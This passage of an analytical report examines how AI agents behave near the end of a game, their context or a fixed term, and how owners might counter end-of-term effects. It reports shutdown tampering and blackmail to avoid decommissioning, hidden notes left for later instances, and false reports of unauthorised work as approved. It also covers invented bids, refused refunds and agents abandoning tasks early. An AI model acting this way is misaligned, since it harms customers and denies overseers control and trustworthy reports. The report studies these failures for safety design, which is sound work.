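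People playing this game typically start by giving about half their tokens and then give less each round, with a drop of about 0.9 tokens a round in the data Teo used for comparison. Models of every size kept their contributions level or raised them slightly. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, gave between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had a known one. But when Teo pointed out that a round was the last, the model gave its usual amount in all but one of the settings tested. The smaller models gave about the same with either kind of ending.

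Agents in the quantity game did not cooperate steadily when they weren't told the number of rounds. Yao and colleagues report that they seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play. The result also depended heavily on the model.

### Do the cooperative models have scruples?

A model that cooperates in the last round might value fairness. In the earlier formula, *m* (how much the agent minds breaking the rule) would then be large enough to outweigh the gain. The reasons Claude models wrote in the 25-model experiment fit this explanation, since they included fairness and mutual benefit even in round 10. Gemini 3 models wrote about trust and reputation through round 9, then about strategy and defection. These written reasons are useful, but they may not be what produced the choices.

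If this is a disposition, it is easy to override in at least some models. Pal and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions for a game of unspecified length. When it was "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost all the time. When told to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five models did. "Be a saint" made four of them cooperate whatever the partner did.

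The original instructions explained how to score points but did not tell the models to try to earn them. A model that gave up 2 points in the last round may therefore not have been trying to get them, like the laboratory players who passed up a cent, so the cooperation of those four models is hard to interpret. An agent with a revenue target differs because its operator has given it a goal to pursue.

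But the instruction to maximise points doesn't always have this effect. GPT-4o mini had such an instruction in the tournaments and kept cooperating even when it lost its place as a result. The wording and the model both matter, but none of these experiments compares play in a known last round with and without that instruction.

### Or do they fail to think ahead?

Another explanation is that these models fail to infer that defecting at the end would benefit them. This is plausible for the small Qwen models. Teo noted that more capable models do defect in the last round and suggested that the ability to work backwards from the end may appear only above a certain size.

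Size or general ability can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4.1 almost always defected in the last round, but the newer Claude Opus 4.6 showed no drop in cooperation from round 9 to round 10. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports that models from all the companies scored fairly similarly on games that test strategic reasoning but differed greatly in their willingness to cooperate. The company that made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than the model's size or reasoning ability.

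Still, a model may be able to work something out but not do so unless asked. The same paper acknowledges that the Claude models may simply not be inclined to apply backward induction to decisions about cooperation. Researchers could test this by asking a model, separately from the game, which choice earns more points in round 10. A model that answers correctly but still cooperates in the game has at least not overlooked the chance to earn more by defecting.

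### Or are they repeating a textbook?

The prisoner's dilemma is among the most studied games, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about it. A model that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth might be repeating an answer from that text instead of working it out. Neutral labels such as L and R only partly prevent this, because a model could still recognize the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

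Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models were unlikely to be relying on recall, because the tournaments had random endings and unfamiliar opponents, so no published answer would fit. They also collected nearly 32,000 written explanations, in which the models often discussed how long the match might last and what kind of opponent they faced. But recall could still explain the clearest result, Gemini's collapse in cooperation at a 75% chance of ending, because textbooks commonly advise defecting if you will probably play only once.

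Other results look like recall. The three models that switched to constant defection when told to maximise their own points chose a poor strategy, because constant defection over several rounds against a partner who retaliates earns less than cooperating. They seem to have associated the selfish wording with the selfish-sounding move. Teo similarly suggests that the largest Qwen model had learned that people cooperate less in games with a fixed end, and applied this to the whole game without keeping track of the rounds.

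*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) shows how language models can apply a rule about short games to longer ones. Groups of four models played a series of short games, including three-round prisoner's dilemmas. After each game, another model wrote a strategic lesson from the results, and the players received the lessons before the next game. They finished with a ten-round game in which they could contribute to a common fund and pay to punish each other.

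Groups that had played the whole series earned 27.4% less in the final game than groups that played only that game. One player explained that it would defect from round 1 because the earlier lessons suggested that mutual defection would dominate. When Madmoun and Lahlou kept the series of games but replaced the lessons with bland advice, such as considering the options carefully, the groups earned more than those with no preparation. The lessons had lowered earnings when players applied them to a final game with ten rounds and a way to punish defectors.

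The models were given these lessons as notes in their instructions, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model learns such a rule in training. It does suggest that an end-of-term effect could appear long before a job ends, if an agent keeps notes from many short jobs and applies their lessons to a long one.

The best evidence of calculation is the final quantity of 5.25 in the game that Yao and colleagues used. A model could recall the general advice to be selfish in the last round, but it would have to work out 5.25 from the payoffs and the other agent's last move. One choice in one run is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model can recall the general advice and then calculate how to apply it.

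The explanations probably apply to different models. Inattention to the last round accounts well for the small Qwen models, while a disposition to cooperate is the more natural explanation for the recent Claude models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro fairly clearly recognised the last round and took the gain. Their partner loses whether they recalled that move or worked it out, but the difference matters more for predicting what they would do in a situation that looks nothing like a textbook game.

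### From one version to the next

The most recent models in these experiments are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer ones since. These results are a poor guide to how the newer models behave. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in every last round it played against other models, while Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round against programs. Those two tests differed, so the change of model may not be the only cause. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 were tested the same way, and cooperation dropped in the last round with 4.5 but not with 4.6.

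Overall cooperation has changed just as much. It fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's smaller models, but rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3 among Google's Flash models. An operator who has tested how an agent behaves just before its authority expires would need to repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes, even if the job, instructions and expiry date stay the same.

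## Working AI agents near the end of their context or time

In the game experiments, researchers could tell a model which round was the last. A working agent often has to estimate how much context or time it has left, and it can be wrong. The best-documented case is a coding agent that hurried to finish because it misjudged how much room it had left.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and "context anxiety"

In September 2025, the company Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025) reported that the new model raised Devin's planning performance by 18% and its overall test scores by 12%. The model also behaved differently enough from earlier ones that Cognition had to rethink how Devin worked.

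One difference was that Anthropic had built a running count of remaining context into the model. Cognition found that this changed the model's behaviour, as Nolan reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). When the window was nearly full, the model started summarising its work and making quicker decisions so that it could finish. That would be sensible if space were short, but Cognition also saw it cut corners or leave tasks unfinished when it had plenty left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and was "very precise about these wrong estimates". It is unclear why a model with built-in tracking would get the number wrong.

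Cognition responded by switching on a trial mode with a window of one million tokens, but capping use at 200,000, the size of the ordinary window. A model that had used 150,000 tokens would think it had 850,000 left, although Cognition would still stop it after another 50,000. With the larger window, the model worked normally again and stopped taking the shortcuts.

This was an engineering fix, not a controlled trial, and the million-token mode might have differed in some other way. Still, the most natural explanation is that the model had been hurrying because of its estimate of how much context it had left.

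Anthropic called the same pattern "context anxiety", in which a model starts wrapping up its work too soon as it nears what it believes is its context limit. Its engineers had run into the problem while building a harness, the software that runs a model's tools and carries its work from one session to the next. In this harness, one agent split the plan for an application into tasks, and another wrote the code one feature at a time.

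Compaction, in which the same agent continues from a summary of its earlier work, wasn't enough to keep Sonnet 4.5 on task because the anxiety could persist. The engineers instead used resets, which cleared the context window and started a fresh agent with a structured note describing the state of the work and the next steps. In effect, they made a good handover a routine part of the job. But resets made the system slower and more complicated, used extra tokens, and depended on the note containing everything the next agent needed.

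When the engineers moved to Claude Opus 4.5, they found that it had "largely removed that behavior on its own", so they dropped the resets and ran each job as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes a slightly stronger claim, that with Opus 4.5 in the same harness the behaviour was "gone" and the resets had become "dead weight".

Neither account explains the difference. Training may have removed the habit, or Opus 4.5 may have had less to react to, because it doesn't receive the running count that Sonnet 4.5 does.

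### Hurrying without self-interest

Context anxiety counts as an end-of-term effect if "knowing" the end can include being wrong about it. Sonnet 4.5 acted differently because it believed the end was near. Such effects are usually explained by the fact that later rewards and punishments can no longer reach the agent, but that explanation isn't needed here. A coding agent that runs out of room halfway through a change may leave the program broken, so a careful agent with little room left should skip optional work, save what it has and write a summary. Sonnet 4.5 took more notes near the end of its window, as a careful agent would. Much of what it did was reasonable given its mistaken estimate of how much room it had left.

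A sales representative who wrongly believes that Friday is their last day might also rush the handover notes for honourable reasons. The employer could distinguish this from self-interest by varying how closely it checks the work. A representative taking advantage of the last week would cut corners mainly where the employer was unlikely to notice, and would keep quiet about it. One who was only short of time would drop whatever seemed least important, whether or not anyone checked. Neither Cognition nor Anthropic reported such a comparison.

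Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, looked for the habit using puzzles for which they could check whether a model had enough room. They gave six models 270 versions of the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves and twelve take 4,095. All the puzzles fitted within the models' token limits. A panel of language models read the reasoning and identified the failures in which a model gave up, claiming it lacked the capacity to finish.

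| Model | Share of failures in which the model gave up for this reason |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% |
| o4 Mini | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% |

Sonnet 4.5, the model that made the habit well known, ranks near the bottom. Writing out one long solution is quite different from working on a program for hours, so this result doesn't contradict what Cognition saw. It suggests that a short puzzle is a poor test of how an agent will behave on a long job.

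After each attempt, Igbinedion and colleagues asked the model how many tokens the solution had required. Models that had shown context anxiety overestimated by about 24%, and the others underestimated by about 19%. The researchers conclude that models give up partly because they overestimate how many tokens a task will take. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that gives up early uses few tokens, so even an accurate estimate for the full solution would be higher than the number it used.

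Their training result is more convincing. When they trained a model further on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no such worries, context anxiety fell by more than half, even though the training told the model nothing new about its limits. The models had apparently learned a habit of abandoning work they could do.

Instructions can also greatly change when a model compacts its context. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026), models chose the timing themselves. When told to consider compacting only at 85% of the budget, most waited until close to that point. Without that instruction, Kimi's median first compaction came at 29% of a 128,000-token budget instead of about 84%. The Opus model in the study compacted at a median of 16%, with more than 100,000 tokens still free.

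The researchers call this context anxiety too, but it may have little to do with approaching the end of the context. They point out that developers train many models to keep their context short, which can save money. With a 32,000-token budget, letting Kimi K3 decide when to compact its context reduced the total input it processed on one set of tasks by 41%. An agent that compacts early to save tokens may be ignoring how much room is left.

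None of these results requires a model to care whether it continues to exist. Other researchers have tested more directly whether models care, and found that some interfered with a shutdown more often when the instructions described it as permanent. Critics reply that ambiguous instructions explain much of this behaviour, because the models were also told to finish their tasks.

### Do agents know what time it is?

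A model could in principle count the text in its context, but that text doesn't show how much time has passed unless someone adds that information.

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) tested whether agents notice time passing. Two copies of the GPT-5.1 model that powered ChatGPT at the time negotiated a job offer, one as the hiring manager and one as the candidate. They had four, five or six minutes to agree on salary, holidays and other terms. Each message used up time as if someone were speaking it at 150 words a minute. Both agents knew this rule and the total time. In half of the 600 negotiations, they also saw how many seconds were left at every turn.

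Agents that knew only the total time reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations, or 4%. Agents that could also see the time left reached one in 97 of 300, or 32%. They made much the same offers as the first group, but their odds of accepting a given offer were more than six times higher.

When Sehgal and colleagues limited negotiations to five to nine messages instead of a number of minutes, at least 98% ended in a deal at every limit, so the problem was not a general inability to negotiate. Most of the game experiments also measured time in rounds, so they may overstate how well an agent would notice a deadline set in hours or days.

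Agents reminded at each turn that the deadline was approaching, without being told how much time was left, made even more deals than agents given a countdown. In a later batch, an instruction to keep track of the time raised GPT-5.1's deal rate from 2% to 36%, but slightly lowered that of the smaller GPT-5-mini. The benefit of a countdown was statistically significant for only five of the ten models and settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached almost no deals with or without one, so its trouble may have been with the negotiation itself.

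Many agents can now look up the time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave three recent agents access to a clock and asked them to work on 222 tasks for set periods, from just over a minute to 60 hours. They also asked the agents to forecast how long each task would take without a set period, and compared the forecasts with separate runs.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
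|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical error in following the request | Factor of 2.9 | Factor of 1.8 | Factor of 1.2 |
| Change in working time when the request was 16 times longer | 1.9 times longer | 5.0 times longer | 12.1 times longer |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 83% | 66% |

Fable mostly worked for as long as it estimated the task needed. It overran 79% of the shortest time requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. It followed the requests more closely on open-ended work where there was always more to improve. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable and Astra in each other's software, most of the gap between them remained, so it came mainly from the models.

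Astra kept time best, but it didn't always work for the whole time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the records of 49 on-time Astra runs, excluding simple question-answering. In 11 of them, Astra was still making progress near the end. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to have finished and then slept until the time was up. Astra may have had nothing useful left to do in those 14 runs, even though sleeping looks like shirking. On about two-thirds of tasks, it scored the same with the longest requested time as with the shortest.

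The agents could usually use timestamps and other clues in a finished job's record to tell how long it had taken. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the clues, Sol's typical error grew from 7% to a factor of more than five, and the other two agents were off by a factor of about 2.6. Most of the large errors by Sol and Astra came from short quiz questions. An agent's ability to judge time therefore seems to depend heavily on what its operator lets it read.

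Not telling an agent when it will stop may not prevent an end-of-term effect, because a capable agent could find out for itself. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a report of agents that apparently tried to find out when their own runs would end.

### Judging how much work is left

To pace a job, an agent must judge how much work remains as well as how much time or budget it has. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BAGEN* with five models on four kinds of task: solving a box-pushing puzzle, searching for information, repairing software and managing a warehouse. They recorded complete runs, then showed the model each run up to a certain point, along with what it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible.

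In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. They were also slow to recognise failure. After using 60% of the budget on runs that eventually failed, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time. That figure fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. An agent like this is likely to start wrapping up too late, whereas Cognition's agent started too early.

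A model can also be wrong about how much context it has already used. *Context Language Models* (2026) asked three models to estimate the length of their prompts and reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low, which could cause an agent to run out of room unexpectedly. Including a token count in the text improved the estimates, especially when the count appeared near the question.

Whether agents overestimate or underestimate seems to depend on the model and on what they are asked to estimate. The three agents in *AgentTime* mostly overestimated how long they would take. Each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes, but the median job took Fable 13 minutes, Astra 10 and Sol 6. Lin and colleagues tested different models and measured tokens, money and other resources instead of minutes. An operator can't know whether an agent will be too early or too late without testing it on the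 kind of job it will do.

Even late and imprecise judgements can be useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run as soon as the model declared the task impossible would save between 28% and 64% of the tokens on failed runs, depending on the model, and lower the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

### Businesses that close on a known day

Year-long business simulations should be a good place to look for end-of-term effects. In one, described in Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2026), the agent runs a vending-machine business and its score is the money it holds after 365 days. The current version includes customers who demand refunds, according to the research group Epoch AI. On day 364, a $3.50 refund lowers the final score by $3.50, and any goodwill it earns will mostly come too late to raise the score. An agent that cared only about its score would stop paying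 refunds near the end. It would also stop buying stock it couldn't sell in time, which would be good management.

Agents in these simulations have behaved badly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude Opus 5 competed with other models. Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Opus 5 also invented bids from rival suppliers and broke 11 truces with competitors. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty.

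That reasoning would apply on day 20 as well as on day 360. In the earlier formula, the agent expected *L*, its later loss from breaking the rule, to be close to zero from the start, so the end date could barely lower it. Some agents may also care less about customers they know to be simulated. Petersson quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment for that reason.

No published analysis seems to compare how agents behave in the last weeks of these simulations with how they behave earlier in the year. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) creates the same incentive by giving an agent ¥100,000 and a year to make as much money as possible on a simulated Chinese marketplace. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts agents in charge of a software company with $1 million and scores them on their cash after 500 days. Research in this company takes days or weeks to pay off, so an agent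 maximising its score should cut research shortly before day 500, much as some departing chief executives are said to do.

Chen and colleagues describe how the agents' behavior changed over the run, but not whether the end date caused the changes. Claude Opus 4.8 tried many things early on and became more passive after building up some cash. Claude Opus 4.7 began cutting spending sooner, while Claude Fable 5 was still adjusting its strategy late in the run.

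Even a clear drop in activity during the last weeks wouldn't by itself show an end-of-term effect. In *MerchantBench* (2026), some agents running online shops gradually did less and failed to follow up on their earlier decisions. Such an agent will be least active at the end even if it ignores the date. Agents can also be short-sighted when their assignment has no end date. Petersson's company, Andon Labs, put a Claude model in charge of a real radio station indefinitely, and the model quickly spent whatever money came in, partly on new songs.

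Researchers could separate these explanations by telling some agents that a shop will close after 365 days and others that it will close after 730, then comparing the two groups around day 350. If both have become equally passive, the end date is probably not the reason.

Existing records can't replace such a test. *CEO Arena* (2026), which ran a 500-day simulation with eight competing companies, originally valued leftover stock at about 31% of its purchase price. To check how much the results depended on that value, it recalculated the scores with the stock worth nothing. But the agents had made all their decisions under the original rules. The paper acknowledges that finding out how agents would respond to a different horizon would require new runs.

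## What a fixed expiry date would do to an AI agent, and what could offset it

Suppose a company gives an AI agent 360 days to run its online shop, and nobody can extend the term. (If the owner could renew it, the agent's conduct on the final day could still affect whether another term followed, so this would not be a last period.) What the agent does in its last weeks depends on what it values as well as on the date, and four possibilities for what it values lead to quite different predictions.

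### Four agents with the same last day

An agent that values only its score before expiry most closely resembles the self-interested player of game theory. Its behaviour changes once the time left is shorter than the delay before bad consequences arrive. If customers take 30 days to return faulty goods, selling those goods costs the agent refunds until day 330 and nothing after that. The agent would also drop work whose benefits come after expiry, such as documenting the stock system. A fine that takes two years to arrive never affects the score, so the agent would ignore that risk from the first day.

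This agent has no reason to resist its expiry if the score stops on day 360 whatever happens. But if the score adds up sales for as long as the agent operates, each extra week adds that week's sales to the score, so the agent gains by delaying its own shutdown.

An agent whose goal can only be achieved after its expiry date has until that date to advance it. Suppose a bookshop's owner asks an agent to make the shop the country's leading bookseller within five years, and the agent will expire before then. It might work faster or leave thorough instructions. It might also try to prevent its successor from undermining the goal, by signing a ten-year supply contract or locking the successor out of the pricing system.

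The expiry date also affects when an unauthorised step is worth trying. Suppose honest work adds 1 point to the goal each day. An unauthorised step would add 50 points but succeeds only one time in five, and if it fails, the owner removes the agent at once. The expected gain is 10 points whenever the agent tries it. With 100 days left, the 80% chance of removal means an expected loss of 80 points of honest work, and with ten days left the expected loss is 8. The step is therefore worth trying only in the last 12 days, and the agent does best to wait until the last day. An agent that expected to keep working for years would never reach that point, so an expiry date meant as a safety measure can give an agent a reason to take the step.

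In a fictional test, a model with the goal of serving American interests learns from a company's emails that management is about to wipe it, and that Kyle, who is in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Models that chose to blackmail Kyle often argued that decommissioning would end their ability to serve the goal, which gave them a reason to prevent it even if they didn't value survival for its own sake. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model reasoning in roughly this way.

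Less dramatic tests produce less of this behaviour. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one task, the agent had to submit its analyses before its machine shut down, and it could request an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls. Across all seven tasks, agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. The shutdown task was one of three that produced 73 of the 86 cases. The researchers did not vary the time left, however, so we can't tell how much of the tampering came from the approaching shutdown.

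An agent that follows trained norms however much time it has left would treat customers the same on day 359 as on day 20. It would still stop ordering stock that would arrive too late to sell, but that is good management. In the earlier formula, *m* (how much the agent minds breaking the rule) is larger than anything it could gain by breaking it, so the expiry date does no harm.

Finally, an agent might care about its successors or about copies of itself. Its horizon then extends past its expiry, which gives it a reason to leave clean accounts and useful notes. This benefits the owner as long as the successor's interests match the owner's, which they may not. Hadfield and Koh describe a safety test in which a Claude model that expected its memory to be wiped tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself. Such notes can be a conscientious handover or a way around oversight, depending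 on whether the owner can read them.

In one *Instrumental Choices* task, agents answering support tickets could pass information on through an official handoff queue or hide notes for later sessions. Hidden notes seem to have been rare, since this task and three others together produced only 13 of the 86 shortcuts.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Employers influence people with rewards such as profit shares and penalties such as fines. Kolt doubts that either will transfer easily to AI agents, which have no salary to protect or retirement to pay for. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize".

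Kolt divides the ways of enforcing an agent's duties into ending the relationship, legal penalties, and informal sanctions such as a damaged reputation. Threatening to end the relationship doesn't deter an agent on its last day, because the relationship is ending anyway. Legal penalties and informal sanctions work only on an agent that minds losing money, freedom or standing.

A designer could try to build in such concerns, but Kolt thinks this might backfire. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt cites, points out that an AI program that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else. Agency law exists to deal with such conflicts. An agent that valued its own freedom might also resist being shut down on its expiry date. A pension would only motivate an AI agent that had been given a reason to want one, and giving it that reason could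 do more harm than the end-of-term effect.

Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem, because people tend to cause harm through disloyalty, whereas AI agents often cause it through incompetence, especially on unfamiliar tasks. The last week of a job is full of unfamiliar tasks, such as closing accounts and transferring passwords, and a bonus would not have helped the coding agent that rushed because it misjudged its remaining context. But incompetence doesn't explain everything. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues audited the shortcuts and confirmed 83 as attempts to get the task done. In 69 of those, the agent crossed a limit after opening the relevant policy or another document that stated it.

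Another difference is that employees vary and usually leave one at a time, while a company might run 1,000 copies of the same agent whose authority all ends on December 31. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies may make the same mistakes, which then don't average out. They mention the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a market fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Staggering the expiry dates would be an easy precaution. In the long laboratory experiment with people, a minority of steady cooperators kept the others cooperating, but a group of identical copies might not include such a minority.

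Because an agent can be copied, its owner can put a hundred copies through a simulated last day before giving any of them real authority, which an employer cannot do with an employee. The simulation may mislead if the agent recognises it as a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of such recognition in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but their search could not detect suspicions that a model did not express.

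AI agents differ from departing employees most in when their behavior is shaped. An employee can weigh what they still stand to lose this week, but a model's tendencies come largely from training, and in an ordinary deployment its work doesn't change its weights. It may keep a rule in its last days because training rewarded the rule, even though nobody can enforce it any longer. It may also treat an ordinary day as its last because the situation resembles the end of a training episode. Its behavior near an expiry date therefore depends mainly on how far the lessons of training carry over to a situation that training may not have included.

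### Whether trained conduct holds on the last day

Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to misbehave when it had the chance. Before this training, the model misbehaved in an average of 22% of tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

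The most efficient training data consisted of conversations, quite unlike the tests, in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of these conversations improved test results as much as about 85 million tokens of tempting scenarios that resembled the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. When a model with this training faced the wipe, it considered blackmail but rejected it, accepting that the company's new leadership had a right to change direction.

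This suggests that drilling an agent on last-day temptations is the wrong place to start. Drilling could improve its results on last-day tests without improving its conduct elsewhere, which would make those tests less informative. Teaching the agent why a customer is owed a refund even when the shop is about to change hands might carry over to more situations. But Kutasov and colleagues measured blackmail and sabotage, not coasting or neglected handovers. They also say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to game its score if its other training encouraged that. Training that stops counting results on the last day could encourage it.

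Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the obvious method generalised poorly. Their better methods have not settled whether alignment training can be made to generalise reliably.

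Good conduct during training can also hide differences that appear later. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models can receive identical alignment fine-tuning and still adopt different values, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. Two shop agents might pay every refund in training, one because customers are owed their money and the other because complaints lower its score. Their records would match until the expiry date was too close for complaints to arrive in time, when the second agent would lose its reason to pay refunds.

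An agent's written reasoning may not show which of the two it is, because a model can solve some problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

Recent failures are another reason for caution. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud while working as autonomous agents. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment problems behind the incidents: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Both would be worrying in an agent with a single task to finish on its last day. An agent may keep its norms to the end, but its owner should not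 rely on that.

### A shortcut that pays before the date

Suppose the shop agent can sell stock that it knows to be faulty. This adds 8 points to its results before expiry and causes a penalty of 20 points afterwards if anyone traces the fault to the agent. If trainers score the agent at expiry, the shortcut earns +8, and training makes it more common. If they wait and score the agent again later, with a 50% chance of discovery, the shortcut is worth

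8 − 0.5 × 20 = −2,

and training makes it less common. Later scoring deters this shortcut only when the chance of discovery is above 40%.

Trainers can raise the penalty for misconduct that is less likely to be discovered. Deferred reward for people follows the same logic, but large bonds are difficult to use in practice, whereas a trainer only has to enter a larger number.

With a 10% chance of discovery, raising the penalty to 100 points again makes the shortcut worth −2. But if the later check wrongly penalizes 5% of honest sales, each honest sale loses 5 points on average, and the agent may learn to avoid selling anything that could look suspicious. Later scoring also penalizes the shortcut only if it is discovered. If the agent in the original example could alter the records and cut the chance of discovery from 50% to 20%, the shortcut would be worth 8 − 4 = 4 points, and training would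 reward the cover-up as well.

Later scoring works in training because training adjusts the model's weights only after the final score is in. The agent doesn't have to be present for the penalty or even predict it. In a simulated shop, three months of complaints may take only minutes to simulate.

The promise of a later penalty works differently on a model whose weights are fixed than on an employee. An employee fears losing a pension because they will later have to live without it. An operator could write in an agent's instructions that auditors will check its sales in 90 days and penalise any misconduct, and this might well change what the agent does, because models respond to their instructions. But by the time of the audit, the agent's authority will have ended, its weights will be unchanged, and it will have no account from which to deduct anything. The model will respond to the promise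 only if its training taught it to, and it will respond in the same way if the operator never intends to hold the audit.

A developer can still train the next model on the audit's findings, but this won't improve the agent that sold the faulty stock. Real audits are also slow, and blame is as hard to assign as it is with a departed manager.

### Hiding or randomising the date

An owner could leave the expiry date out of the agent's instructions. An agent that doesn't know the date can't react to it, but it also can't prepare a handover or stop ordering stock in time. Capable agents may still work out the date from files and clocks.

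Hiding the date also raises a problem of honesty. An operator who tells the agent that it will run indefinitely, rather than saying nothing, is lying. If such lies appear in training data or in notes from earlier agents, later agents will have reason to doubt other things the operator tells them, including warnings about audits.

The owner could avoid lying to the agent by openly making the end date random, for example by telling it that its authority has a 1% chance of ending each day. But random endings didn't fully prevent end-of-term effects in people, and an agent that calculates correctly may still misbehave.

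In the faulty stock example, complaints might arrive 30 days after a sale and lower the score only if the agent is still running. Under the fixed term, with a 50% chance of discovery, the shortcut loses 2 points on average until day 330 and gains 8 after that, because the agent will have stopped before complaints arrive. If the agent instead has a 1% chance of ending each day, it has a 74% chance of still running when complaints arrive. This lowers the expected penalty from 10 points to 7.4, so the shortcut gains 0.6 points on average on any day. If the daily chance is 0.5%, the agent has an 86% chance of still running, and the shortcut loses 0.6 points on average on any day.

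Randomising the expiry date therefore helps only if the average term is long compared with the time misconduct takes to come to light. Otherwise, the agent has a small temptation to misbehave all year instead of a strong one in its final month. Randomising also denies security staff the firm end date they wanted, and if a maximum term is added, any agent that reaches it will again know its last day.

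A better design might end the agent's authority before it ends the agent's operation. The owner would tell the agent at the start that its power to act will stop without notice, and that it will then have a day to write its handover. The agent could plan for this, and nobody would have deceived it. It would be unable to finish whatever it was doing when its authority stopped, so this design suits an agent running a shop better than one repairing a database.

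### Handovers that the successor judges

Requiring an agent to hand over its work well makes some of what happens after its expiry date matter while it is still running. In training, the outgoing agent's score could include how well a successor does with the accounts and notes it inherits. Good documentation would then raise the agent's score, so even an agent that cared only about its score would have a reason to write it. A human manager's successor may be unusually good or bad, which makes it hard to judge the handover by the successor's results, but trainers can start ten copies of an AI successor from the same handover and average their results.

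The successor needs access to the underlying records as well as the notes, and time to check them before it takes over, because agents don't always describe their own work accurately. In *Instrumental Choices*, a Gemini model described an unauthorised transfer of another team's budget as finance-approved. In the shutdown task, two models presented an analysis as officially submitted when it was not. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't treat these false reports as proof of deliberate deception, but a successor that relied on them would be misled either way.

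A successor that benefits from looking good has a reason to blame problems on the agent whose work it is judging. A successor that is a copy of the outgoing agent might miss the same errors, or be too lenient if the model favours its own copies. A different model would be a safer judge, but the owner would then have to pay for two sets of work during the overlap. In any case, the outgoing agent should leave its notes where the owner can read them.

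Outside training, a successor's verdict has the same weakness as the audit, because it comes too late to affect a model with fixed weights. An owner can avoid this by having the successor check the accounts while the outgoing agent can still correct them, and by not accepting the work as complete until the successor has accepted it.

### Tighter limits near the end

The owner could also require human approval for irreversible acts in the agent's last weeks, such as large payments, deletions and contracts that outlast the agent. This works whatever the agent values, whether it is chasing its score or trying to secure a goal for the next decade, as long as the approver can recognise a bad request.

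The limits should begin when the incentive does. If they begin ten days before expiry, a score-driven agent could sell the faulty stock the day before they start. If complaints take 30 days to arrive, the owner should restrict risky sales from day 330, because complaints about any earlier sale can still arrive in time to affect the score. The same limits would cover the forbidden step that was worth trying only in the last 12 days, provided the agent can continue its ordinary work and so still has something to lose before those 12 days begin.

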